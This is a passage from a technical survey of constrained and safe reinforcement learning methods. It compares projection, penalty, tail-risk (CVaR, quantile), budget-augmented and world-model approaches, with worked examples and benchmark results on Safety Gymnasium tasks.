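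### Projection, first-order updates and switching

PCPO, introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), splits each update into two steps. It first takes the best reward step within the trust region, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. In the example above, it goes to (0.08, 0.06) and then to (0.06, 0.06), gaining 4.2 points of reward, compared with 4.8 for CPO.

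PCPO's advantage appears when the current policy is far over the limit. When the current cost is 32, PCPO ends at (−0.14, 0.06), which brings the predicted cost back to 25 in one update but loses 3.8 points of reward. The step is 0.15 long, which takes it outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable. PCPO's worst-case bound equals CPO's when the current policy is within the limit and grows with the size of the violation when it is not.

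In four tasks, two with robots and two with traffic control, PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. It did less well in a later comparison in *CSPO*, with returns of 1,729 on the Ant velocity task and 4,706 on Humanoid, compared with 3,056 and 6,213 for CPO. Both methods met the cost limit. The CUP method, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), keeps the projection but uses different predictions of reward and cost.

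FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed in 2020, avoids the Fisher matrix. It first ignores the network and solves for the best action probabilities in each state, which are proportional to

πₖ(a|s) · exp((A_R − νA_C)/κ).

If two actions are equally likely and their exponents are 0.5 and −0.5, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%. Ordinary gradient steps then train the network to match these probabilities. Each update takes less computation this way, but the network may not match the probabilities exactly, and the method still has to estimate ν.

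CRPO (2021) does not use a Lagrange multiplier. It takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to reduce cost otherwise, so it can alternate between the two near the limit. Its successor, PCRPO, averages the two gradients near the limit, first removing the conflicting parts if they point in opposing directions. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) could not include either method in its comparison because neither has public code.

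*SB-TRPO* addresses a flaw in CPO's recovery step that is most serious when the limit is zero. Suppose an agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one of two actions incurs a cost. The agent should enter and take the other action. The recovery step lowers the cost partly by making the agent enter less often. At a zero limit CPO never leaves recovery, so an agent that initially enters half the time can never earn more than half of the best reward. SB-TRPO requires only a fraction (75% in the experiments) of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the rest of the trust region to improve the reward. With the earlier gradients, its ideal step loses 1 point of reward, while the recovery step loses 4.

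Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows the results on PointGoal2.

| Method | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 0.1 | 17 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 2.8 | 42 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 |

CPO had the lowest cost in the table, but its negative return means the robot made no useful progress. SB-TRPO earned a positive return at a much lower cost than PPO with a multiplier, but only 68% of its episodes had zero cost. When the cost limit is zero, the cost can never fall below it, so a learned multiplier can never decrease, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

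*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the trust region. Its method, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound near the cost limit, so the region contains only policies within the limit. This holds for the true cost, but in practice C-TRPO has to estimate the cost. It also needs a recovery step when the policy is over the limit.

### Barriers and penalties

Penalty methods put the limit d into the objective as a fixed function of the average cost J_C. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds log(d − J_C)/t to the predicted reward. This barrier falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, and a larger t makes it act only very close to the limit. The barrier is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so IPO must start from a policy within the limit. Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) subtracts a multiple of (J_C − d)₊, which is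 zero within the limit and rises linearly beyond it.

These methods differ from a multiplier in the earlier two-action problem, where the best policy takes the costly action with probability p = 0.5. At the correct multiplier, every p gives the same score. With P3O's penalty at weight 1, the score has a slope of +1 below p = 0.5 and −1 above it, so it peaks at the best policy.

P3O's weight must be larger than the correct multiplier, which nobody knows in advance, but an unnecessarily large weight amplifies errors in the cost gradient. The sudden change of slope at the limit can also make training unstable. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth it out with a method called IP3O. With x for the cost minus the limit, IP3O's penalty is a weight η times

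x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Here α is a parameter of the penalty, not a risk level. The penalty is negative when the cost is within the limit, so it rewards the policy for staying slightly below it. The reward levels off at ηα, which keeps the agent from becoming ever more cautious.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, return to the logarithm but replace it, very close to the limit, by a straight line of slope τ. This preemptive penalty still works when the policy is over the limit. They also give the agent a bonus near the limit for behaviour that helps it to stay inside. (They abbreviate their method to PCPO as well, though it has no projection.)

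| Penalty in the two-action problem | Best p | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 0.5 | Any | 0 to 2 |
| P3O, weight 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IPO, t = 20 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Preemptive penalty, τ = 20, no bonus | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| IP3O, η = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| IP3O, η = 1, α = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Smooth penalties gain stability by keeping the policy's cost below the limit. Without the bonus, the preemptive penalty reduces return by at most 1/τ per cost limit, which is 0.05 here and matches the table. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O solves the original problem whenever η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The table contradicts this, because η is twice the correct multiplier and the best policy still leaves part of the permitted cost unused. Their separate error bound does include a loss that grows with α.

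Of the methods compared, IP3O had the lowest violations on the velocity tasks and on a second suite of simulated robots. It was slightly worse than the best method on the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks. Hazra and colleagues set α separately for each suite, at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and an α of 0.1 led to frequent violations. Under their formula, when α is 0.1, the incentive almost vanishes once the cost is one unit below the limit, and the sampling error of a typical batch is much larger than one unit.

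On four velocity tasks with six seeds, the preemptive penalty's returns were 11% to 40% higher than those of the best competitor within the limit, and its costs varied much less. On HalfCheetah, for instance, the 95% interval for the cost was ±16, compared with ±294 for TRPO with a learned multiplier. The limits were half of an unconstrained agent's cost, or between 250 and 465 per episode, so the results are weak evidence of how the penalty performs at the usual limit of 25. The comparison also left out IPO and P3O, the two simplest penalties.

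### Better curvature and steepness

Many benchmark results contradict the near-perfect control of the original CPO experiments. In *KFCPO*, Lim and Yoo (2025) attribute the discrepancy partly to the iterative solver, which approximates the effect of H⁻¹ in a limited number of rounds. They replace it with K-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the full matrix is 4,096 × 4,096. K-FAC approximates it with two 64 × 64 matrices, which are easy to invert directly.

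KFCPO also gives the cost gradient more weight as the average cost nears the limit, and undoes any small update that exceeds the KL cap. Its return was 50.2% higher than the best competitor's within the limit on PointGoal1, and 10.3% higher on CarGoal1. It was the only method to meet the limit on the two Button tasks, though all methods earned little reward on them. Each run lasted only a million steps, with three seeds per task. Lim and Yoo did not test the three changes separately, so the gains could come from the cautious weighting rather than better curvature.

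CSPO keeps a learned multiplier but adds a correction while the policy is over the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost changes more steeply with the policy's parameters. If the cost is 10 over the limit and its gradient has length 50, the nearest point within the limit is about 0.2 away. With a gradient of length 5, it is about 2 away. CSPO moves a fixed fraction of this distance. If that fraction is 30%, the steps are 0.06 and 0.6, and each lowers the cost by about 3. An ordinary penalty takes a step ten times as large in the steeper case, even though a smaller step would be enough there.

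The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem. But it relies on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to obtain when costs are rare. The fraction also needs tuning, and the experiments used 85% for velocity tasks and 30% for navigation.

### When to prefer these methods to a learned multiplier

*CSPO* includes a comparison at a limit of 25 with five seeds. The table gives return and cost for seven of its nine tasks.

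| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | IPO | PPO with a learned multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
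| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| CarButton | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |

CPO's largest excess over the limit is 8.3, far below the 1,400 in the bound, but it meets the limit on only three of the seven tasks. PPO with a learned multiplier meets it on four, IPO on none, and CSPO on all seven. But on HalfCheetah, which the table omits, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO's return was only 2,008.

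CPO does not correct for past errors, which may explain its small but lasting excess on the Goal tasks. If every update targets an average cost of 25 but produces 27, the average stays at 27. A learned multiplier keeps rising until the measured average falls to the limit. The multiplier is therefore the better default when the final policy has to meet an average-cost limit, and a correction like CSPO's can speed up its response.

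CPO and its relatives make more sense when violations during training have serious consequences and training can start from a policy within the limit. They adjust the weight on cost immediately and need no step size for a multiplier. To work well, they also need large batches of fresh episodes and a policy that stays close enough to the limit to avoid long recovery phases. They are poorly suited to stored data because their predictions assume states from the current policy. For very large networks, CPO and PCPO also require a lot of computation because every update uses the Fisher matrix, which FOCOPS and the PPO-based penalties avoid.

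## Limits on the tail of the cost

A policy can meet an average-cost limit of 25 while some of its episodes cost ten times as much. To prevent this, one can limit the high-cost tail of the distribution, but the several ways of doing so give different results even for simple policies. The table uses a limit of 25 and a risk level of 10%.

| Cost per episode | Mean | Episodes over 25 | CVaR | Average excess over 25 |
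|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24 | 24 | 0% | 24 | 0 |
| 20 (80%), 30 (20%) | 22 | 20% | 30 | 1 |
| 22 (95%), 40 (5%) | 22.9 | 5% | 31 | 0.75 |
| 0 (90%), 250 (10%) | 25 | 10% | 250 | 22.5 |

All four policies meet the average limit. If the limit is instead that at most 10% of episodes may cost more than 25, the second policy fails and the last one passes, although the last is by far the most dangerous. Only the first policy meets a CVaR limit of 25. A CVaR limit is always at least as strict as the matching limit on the share of high-cost episodes, because CVaR is never below the quantile where the tail begins.

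### CVaR of the whole episode

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, limited the CVaR of an episode's total cost. With a multiplier λ and the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the objective becomes

E[R] − λ( y + E[(C − y)₊]/α − d ).

Training adjusts the policy and the threshold y to maximise this expression, and λ to minimise it. At α = 10% and y = 25, an episode with a cost of 60 incurs a penalty of 350λ, and one with a cost of 20 incurs none. Gradient steps move y towards the cost that separates the worst 10% of episodes from the rest.

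Every episode still contributes through its reward, so this method doesn't have the blindness to success that pure CVaR training does. But it learns about the tail only from the few episodes whose cost exceeds y. It also needs complete episodes for each update, and it is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum.

### WCSAC and the cost still to come

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and co-workers introduced in 2021, avoids waiting for complete episodes. Its cost critic estimates the mean Q_C and the variance V_C of the discounted cost still to come after action a in state s. It then treats this cost as normally distributed, which gives

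Γ(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + √V_C(s,a) · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is its α-quantile. The factor after the square root is 1.75 at α = 10% and 2.67 at α = 1%. The actor maximises reward minus a multiplier times Γ. *GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, states the constraint as Γ ≤ d at every time step.

Γ differs from the CVaR of the whole episode. In practice, WCSAC averages it over stored states, which understates the risk. Suppose half of all episodes start in a layout where the cost is always 40, and the other half in one where it is always 0. The layout determines the cost, so the critic outputs 40 for the first and 0 for the second. The average is 20, within a limit of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes all cost 40. States late in an episode lower the average further because less cost lies ahead of them. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement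 Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues attribute WCSAC's violations in their experiments to this averaging. The problem is common in Safety Gym because its layouts are random.

Assuming a normal distribution adds another error. The policy that costs 0 or 250 has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75, so the formula gives a CVaR of 157 at α = 10% instead of 250. A 2023 version of WCSAC replaced the normal curve with a quantile critic, which can represent such a distribution but still describes only future cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets its multiplier from the critic's risk estimate, so the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Its method instead updates the multiplier from the CVaR of measured episode costs.

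A tail penalty can also make the agent explore too cautiously to find good behaviour. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate policy to WCSAC for collecting data. When an optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR is within the limit, this policy shifts actions towards high optimistic reward estimates. Otherwise, it shifts them towards lower cost.

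### Limiting a quantile

In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) limit the probability that an episode's discounted cost exceeds d. Requiring this probability to be at most 10% is the same as requiring the 90% quantile of the cost to be at most d. They argue that an insurer setting a premium needs the CVaR, whereas a maker of automated cars needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident.

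A quantile is not an expectation, so the usual policy gradient does not apply to it. Their method, QCPO, gets around this by adding an artificial cost to each step so that the expected total approximately equals the quantile. Suppose a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. Neither action costs anything itself, and they lead to states A and B, from which the 90% quantiles of the remaining cost are 14 and 22. The plain average is 18, but the quantile before the choice is 20. At a total of 20, the probability density is 0.01 from A and 0.03 from B, so a small change to the outcomes from B moves the quantile three times as much. Scaled to average 1, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and

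½ × 0.5 × 14 + ½ × 1.5 × 22 = 20.

QCPO therefore subtracts 7 from the cost of the action that leads to A and adds 11 to the cost of the other action. It computes these adjustments under the previous policy and uses PPO to keep the new policy close to the previous one.

The derivation assumes that each action has a single possible outcome. This is a strong assumption for a method meant to limit the chance of high costs, because it leaves the policy's random choice of actions as the only source of randomness after the initial state. QCPO also needs the probability density in the tail, which it estimates by fitting a Weibull curve, P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^k), to the highest quantiles of a cost critic. The shape parameter k lets the tail fall faster or more slowly than that of a normal distribution.

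Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15 and ten seeds. PPO with an average-cost multiplier kept the mean cost near 15 but exceeded the limit in about 35% of episodes. QCPO kept the share of episodes over the limit close to its targets of 10% and 20% on all three tasks. WCSAC met the targets only on the simplest task, where it earned less reward than QCPO.

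*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits a more extreme quantile, which it estimates by extrapolating with a generalised Pareto distribution. For example, if 10% of episodes cost more than 20, and the amounts above 20 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8, then 1% of episodes cost more than 20 + 8 ln 10, or about 38.4. The method also trains more often on samples with extreme costs, and reweights older samples so that it has enough extreme ones.

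### Spectral limits

Kim and colleagues limit a spectral risk measure of the whole episode's discounted cost. They turn the measure into an expectation by fixing a convex function g of the total cost, much as Moghimi and Ku fix an auxiliary function in their method for returns. A policy gradient can then handle the constraint, using a state that includes the discounted cost so far.

The search for g is the harder part, because alternating between g and the policy can get stuck. SRCPO, by Kim and colleagues, instead describes g by a few breakpoints and trains one policy network that takes them as input. A second model samples breakpoints at random, and training shifts its samples towards those whose policies get the most reward after a penalty for exceeding the limit. For tabular problems with a finite set of breakpoints, the procedure converges to a global optimum, which earlier methods for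 risk constraints could not guarantee.

The experiments limited CVaR at α = 25% on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and on two legged robots with three constraints each. SRCPO earned the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limits. WCSAC earned more on the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limits. Kim and colleagues removed the accumulated cost from the networks' inputs to make the comparison fair to methods that don't use it, so the experiments don't test the version that their theory describes.

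They also compared three risk measures over 500 episodes of the Point robot's Goal task. At similar average costs, a CVaR limit left the widest gap between a typical episode and the worst 1%. The other two measures give extra weight to the most extreme outcomes in the tail.

### Budgets in the state

Another family of methods gives the policy its remaining budget as an input. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) aims to keep every episode within the limit with probability one. This input starts at 1 and falls as costs use up the budget. Once it drops below zero, a fixed penalty −n replaces the task reward at every step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified problem, and the same policy can work with several budgets.

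With a finite penalty, this does not enforce the limit. An agent that exceeds its budget on the last step of a 1,000-step episode receives the penalty n once, while one that exceeds it halfway through receives it about 500 times. The penalty at each step is the same however far the agent is over budget, so an agent already over budget has no reason to avoid further collisions. In a comparison by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the PPO version of Sauté had an average cost of 40 on the CarButton2 task with a budget of 25, so many of its episodes must have exceeded the budget.

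In 2024, Jiang and co-workers proposed a penalty that grows with the cost. It penalizes the whole accumulated cost when that cost first exceeds the budget, and then each later cost as it occurs. At a budget of 25, an episode that costs 25 incurs no penalty and one that costs 26 incurs 26 times the penalty weight, a jump that a critic has to learn. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports that a method of this type with a CVaR limit had costs similar to WCSAC's and often higher returns. But it ran WCSAC at α = 90%, which is almost risk-neutral, so the comparison provides little evidence about tails.

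Early termination, which Sun and co-workers proposed in 2021, ends the episode when the accumulated cost exceeds the budget. The agent loses the reward it could still have earned, which works as a penalty if that reward is positive. The total cost can exceed the budget only by the cost of the final step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured an average cost of 25.9 for PPO with early termination on CarButton1 and CarButton2, with a confidence interval of ±0.1. Such a narrow interval suggests that nearly every episode ran until it exceeded the budget. A low cost then reflects the cut-off more than careful driving. Many real systems also cannot simply stop when they exceed a budget.

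### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps the running cost in the state but leaves the reward alone. For a budget b, it solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[(C − b)₊] ≤ 0.

The excess (C − b)₊ is never negative, so the constraint can hold only if practically no episode exceeds b. Unlike Sauté's penalty, the excess grows with the size of the violation. It is zero when the cost is below b.

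Their simplest example shows why the policy needs the running total. At each step, an agent either collects one point or stops, and its total should be at most 1. A Markov policy that limits only the average total collects a point with a probability of about one half at each step. With negligible discounting, it collects nothing in half of all episodes and at least 2 points in a quarter of them. A policy that tracks its total collects one point and then stops in every episode.

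UCP is a version of soft actor-critic with these parts:

- **Running cost.** The extra input z starts at −b and rises by each cost without discounting. It is the stock of the earlier augmentation methods, applied to cost.
- **Distributional critics.** Separate critics estimate 100 quantiles of future reward and 100 of future cost G. The actor maximises the average reward estimate minus λ times the average of (z + G)₊, plus the usual bonus for randomness.
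- **Multipliers.** Each budget has its own λ, stored in a list of 31 values for budgets from 0 to 30.
- **Random budgets.** Every training episode starts with a budget drawn from that list, so the user can set the limit after training.

Suppose the agent has used 15 of a budget of 25, so z = −10, and an action's remaining cost is equally likely to be 0, 4, 12 or 20. The excesses over the remaining budget of 10 are 0, 0, 2 and 10, which average 3, so the actor's penalty is 3λ. At the start of the episode, with z = −25, the same action would carry no penalty. An average-cost limit would penalize the mean cost of 9 in both cases.

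After measuring the costs of fresh episodes, UCP updates the multiplier for their budget by

λ_b ← (λ_b + η(average excess − ε))₊.

Without the small tolerance ε, λ_b could never fall, because the excess is never negative. On CarGoal1 at a budget of 0, the return was 13.3 without a tolerance, 26.2 with the default of 10⁻⁶ and 28.4 with 10⁻⁴. With only four multipliers, the return at a budget of 5 fell from 30.1 to 0.1.

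One trained policy per seed covers the whole range of budgets. On CarGoal1, its returns were 26.2, 30.1, 32.2 and 33.3 at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, with average costs of 1.5, 2.2, 6.4 and 11.0. Raising the budget from 0 to 5 therefore increased the return by 3.9 points, while raising it from 15 to 25 added only 1.1.

The method extends to several kinds of cost, each with its own running total, critic and multiplier. On CarGoal2, separate budgets of 15 for hazards, touching vases and moving vases gave a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. A single budget of 25 gave a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

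### What the tail limit buys on CarGoal1

Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained versions with some parts removed to measure what each part contributes. The table shows the results on CarGoal1 at a budget of 25, with five seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed.

| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
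| Average-cost limit | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| One fixed budget in training | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average-cost limit and one fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Plain Lagrangian, no running cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Full UCP exceeds the budget about a third as often as the plain Lagrangian version, and by much less when it does. Multiplying the share of episodes over budget by their average overshoot gives an excess of 0.6 per episode for full UCP and 6.7 for the plain version. Full UCP's return is 3.4 points, or 9%, lower, so on this task the tail limit reduces violations but does not raise return. Under the benchmark's usual ranking, the plain version would place above full UCP.

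The plain version's return is also far above the 22.3 of the best standard baseline in the same study. The tail limit cannot explain that gap, because the plain version has no tail limit. Like UCP, it uses distributional critics, sums rewards over ten steps before each critic estimate, and has a discount factor of 0.999.

Full UCP also fails to meet its constraint, since 9.4% of episodes exceed the budget when almost none should. Discounting may contribute, because the critic discounts future costs while the running cost z is undiscounted. At γ = 0.999, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps counts as only 15.8 at the start. Training with one fixed budget nearly eliminates the violations but lowers the return by another 3.2 points.

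On the Ant velocity task, UCP exceeded the budget in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 25.7% for the plain version, but its over-budget episodes had an average cost of 27.6, compared with 42.3. UCP's penalty depends on the size of the excess, so an agent that uses its whole budget can go slightly over many times with little penalty. Someone who needs a guarantee on the share of episodes that exceed the budget should limit that share directly or set the budget below the real limit.

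Moghimi and Ávila Pires say the lack of theory is a key limitation. Earlier work on stock augmentation shows that dynamic programming can solve the problem for a fixed multiplier, but that result uses a discounted running total. They chose an undiscounted total because it matches how the benchmark counts cost and the discounted version performed much worse. They have no principled justification for this choice, and no guarantee that alternating between policy and multiplier reaches an optimum. The zero-gap theorem does not provide this guarantee because it requires a policy strictly within the limit, and no policy can have a negative excess.

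### Can the tail be controlled in navigation?

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes for five standard methods that constrain average cost. This tail cost ranged from 110 to 455 on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They then tried stronger constraints in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, including Sauté-style budgets, multipliers adjusted using the measured tail cost, and quantile critics that penalise the CVaR of future cost. As the constraints tightened, return collapsed towards zero before the tail cost came within the limit.

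The velocity tasks were much easier. A soft actor-critic with a quantile-based CVaR penalty and optimistic exploration kept the worst 10% within the limit on every seed in three of four tasks. Removing either component still left the tail safe on the two of these tasks where this was tested. An ordinary average-cost multiplier with a lower target also kept the tail safe in single-seed tests. A lower target can work because costs are never negative, so the worst 10% of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean. An average of 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 without any tail estimate, although it may be needlessly strict.

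Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton1, only 7% of their agent's episodes were within the limit. They present the link between such episodes and tail control as an association, since the agent controlled the tail only on velocity tasks and failed only on navigation tasks.

UCP's results show that at least one of these failures was not inherent to the task. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 5, UCP had a return of 22.7 and an average cost of 2.4, so its worst 10% of episodes cannot average more than 24. The best average-cost methods in Tetteh and Fleming's study returned about 25.5 there, with a tail cost of at least 110. Part of the difference could be due to UCP's longer training (three million steps instead of one million) or its higher discount factor, which gave later outcomes more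 weight in the critic's estimates.

On PointButton1, guaranteeing a safe tail still lowers the return sharply. The same calculation gives that guarantee only at a budget of 0, where UCP's return is 1.4, compared with 13.4 at a budget of 25.

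## Planning and training in a learned model

UCP learned PointGoal1 from three million steps, or 3,000 episodes. On a physical robot, every collision in those episodes would have been real. A learned model of the environment, often called a world model, can replace much of this interaction. The agent fits a network to its recorded steps, so that the network predicts the next state, the reward and the cost from the current state and action. It then feeds the network's predictions back in as inputs, step after step, to produce an imagined episode, or rollout. With p̂ for the learned model, the problem becomes

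maximise E[R] under p̂ subject to E[C] ≤ d under p̂.

An agent can use the learned model to plan, comparing many action sequences before each real action, or train its actor and critics on steps simulated by the model. In both cases, it enforces the cost limit using predicted costs, which can differ from the real ones.

### Rejecting plans with predicted violations

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, used an ensemble, a set of four or five networks that each learn from a different 80% of the data. A separate classifier predicts whether a state violates the constraint. Before each action, the planner does the following:

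1. Draw 500 random sequences of eight actions.
2. Roll out each sequence in every network. Average the predicted rewards, but at each step use the worst cost that any network predicts.
3. Discard the sequences with a predicted violation, and centre the next round of sampling on the 12 remaining ones with the highest reward. If none is safe, use the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. After at most eight rounds, carry out the first action of the best sequence.

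Rejecting unsafe sequences led to fewer violations than subtracting a large penalty for each violation. With penalties, if only five of the 500 sequences are safe, a planner that keeps the best 12 must keep at least seven unsafe ones, which make unsafe sequences more likely in the next round. In the first 10,000 training steps, the rejecting planner had 16 violations on PointGoal1 and 231 on PointGoal2, compared with 184 and 746 for the same planner with penalties. The rejecting planner's reward was slightly lower.

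On PointGoal1, the planner converged after about 10,000 steps, half of them random, while TRPO with a multiplier needed four million. That is a factor of 400, although Liu and colleagues report 40. The planner also had easier inputs, because they replaced the lidar readings with the relative coordinates of the obstacles. A later version, RCE-PETS, achieved a return of 29.1 on CarGoal1, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires list as the best earlier result within the limit of 25. UCP, which doesn't use a model, has since reached 33.3.

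The planner cannot account for anything more than eight steps ahead, even with a better model. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a similar planner the true simulator and a horizon of 15 steps. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. They attribute this to the lack of a critic for later costs.

### LAMBDA: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

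LAMBDA, from As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, trains an actor and critics on 15-step rollouts, and the critics estimate what comes after. It learns from camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. Training several large image models would be expensive, so LAMBDA trains one, fits a normal distribution to the weights that this network passes through during training, and draws five sets of weights from it. Each set is a plausible model p, and the policy solves

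maximise over π the largest J_R(π,p) subject to the largest J_C(π,p) ≤ d,

where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost. If the five models predict returns of 10, 12, 11, 15 and 9 and costs of 18, 22, 20, 31 and 24, LAMBDA uses 15 and 31. The policy therefore breaks a limit of 25, even though the average predicted cost is 23. Optimism about reward sends the agent to places where the models disagree about what it could earn, and pessimism about cost keeps it away from places that any of the five considers dangerous. A version that averaged the five models found worse and less safe policies, and failed on PointButton1.

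LAMBDA generates 12 million imagined steps for each real episode. Its finished policy met the cost limit of 25 on all six tasks after one or two million real steps. During training, however, its cost averaged between 34 and 46 per 1,000 steps on five of the six tasks, which is above the limit.

The sixth task, PointPush1, had a lower training cost, but the robot hardly learned to push the box. The box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

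### SafeDreamer: planning in a compressed image

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns from imagined rollouts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short code, called a latent state, which a recurrent network carries forward and updates. Other networks predict the reward, the cost and the image from the latent state. The rollouts use only latent states, so the agent doesn't need to generate images during them.

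One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action, much like the ensemble planner. It scales the predicted cost of a 15-step plan up to a full episode and prefers plans that stay under the limit. A second version adds a cost critic and a PID multiplier. The third runs much faster because, instead of planning, it uses an actor trained on imagined steps with a multiplier. Planning earned more reward on PointButton1, perhaps because it can respond to moving obstacles. On PointPush1, only the trained actor reliably learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly.

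Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2 instead of 0, because the cost model outputs small positive numbers even in safe states, so a limit of 0 would rule out every plan. On five image-based tasks, after two million steps, the trained-actor version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, whose limit they had also lowered to 2, at 94.3% lower cost. In a car-racing game where skidding is the cost, the trained-actor version earned a return of 763 at a cost of 0.04, while plain DreamerV3 earned 775 at a cost of 580. On FormulaOne, a racetrack with barriers, staying safe reduced the return more, from 32.2 to 25.3, as the cost fell from 56.4 to 0.4.

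These near-zero costs provide little evidence about rare accidents. On the five main tasks, each measurement averages ten test episodes per training run, and each task has five runs, for a total of 50 episodes. An accident that happens in 1% of episodes would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### Using a plan only when it beats the policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, show why a fixed cost threshold for plans is hard to set. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic predicts high costs everywhere. A low threshold then rejects nearly every plan and the agent stops exploring, while a high threshold allows violations. Their agent, SPOWL, instead compares plans with its own policy. It favours three-step plans with at least the policy's average predicted reward and at most its average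 predicted cost. It then takes a plan's first action only if the critics rate that action at least as good as the policy's in both reward and cost. More than 60% of its actions came from plans.

The table gives return and cost. LAMBDA learned from images with a cost limit of 25, for one million steps on the Point and Car Goal tasks and two million on the others. The other columns come from the SPOWL experiments, which used five million steps and sensor readings instead of images. TD-MPC2 is the unconstrained planner that SPOWL is based on.

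| Task | LAMBDA (2022) | SafeDreamer, rerun | SPOWL (2025) | TD-MPC2, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 / 11.2 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 / 9.1 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 / 21.7 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 / 21.4 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 23.1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
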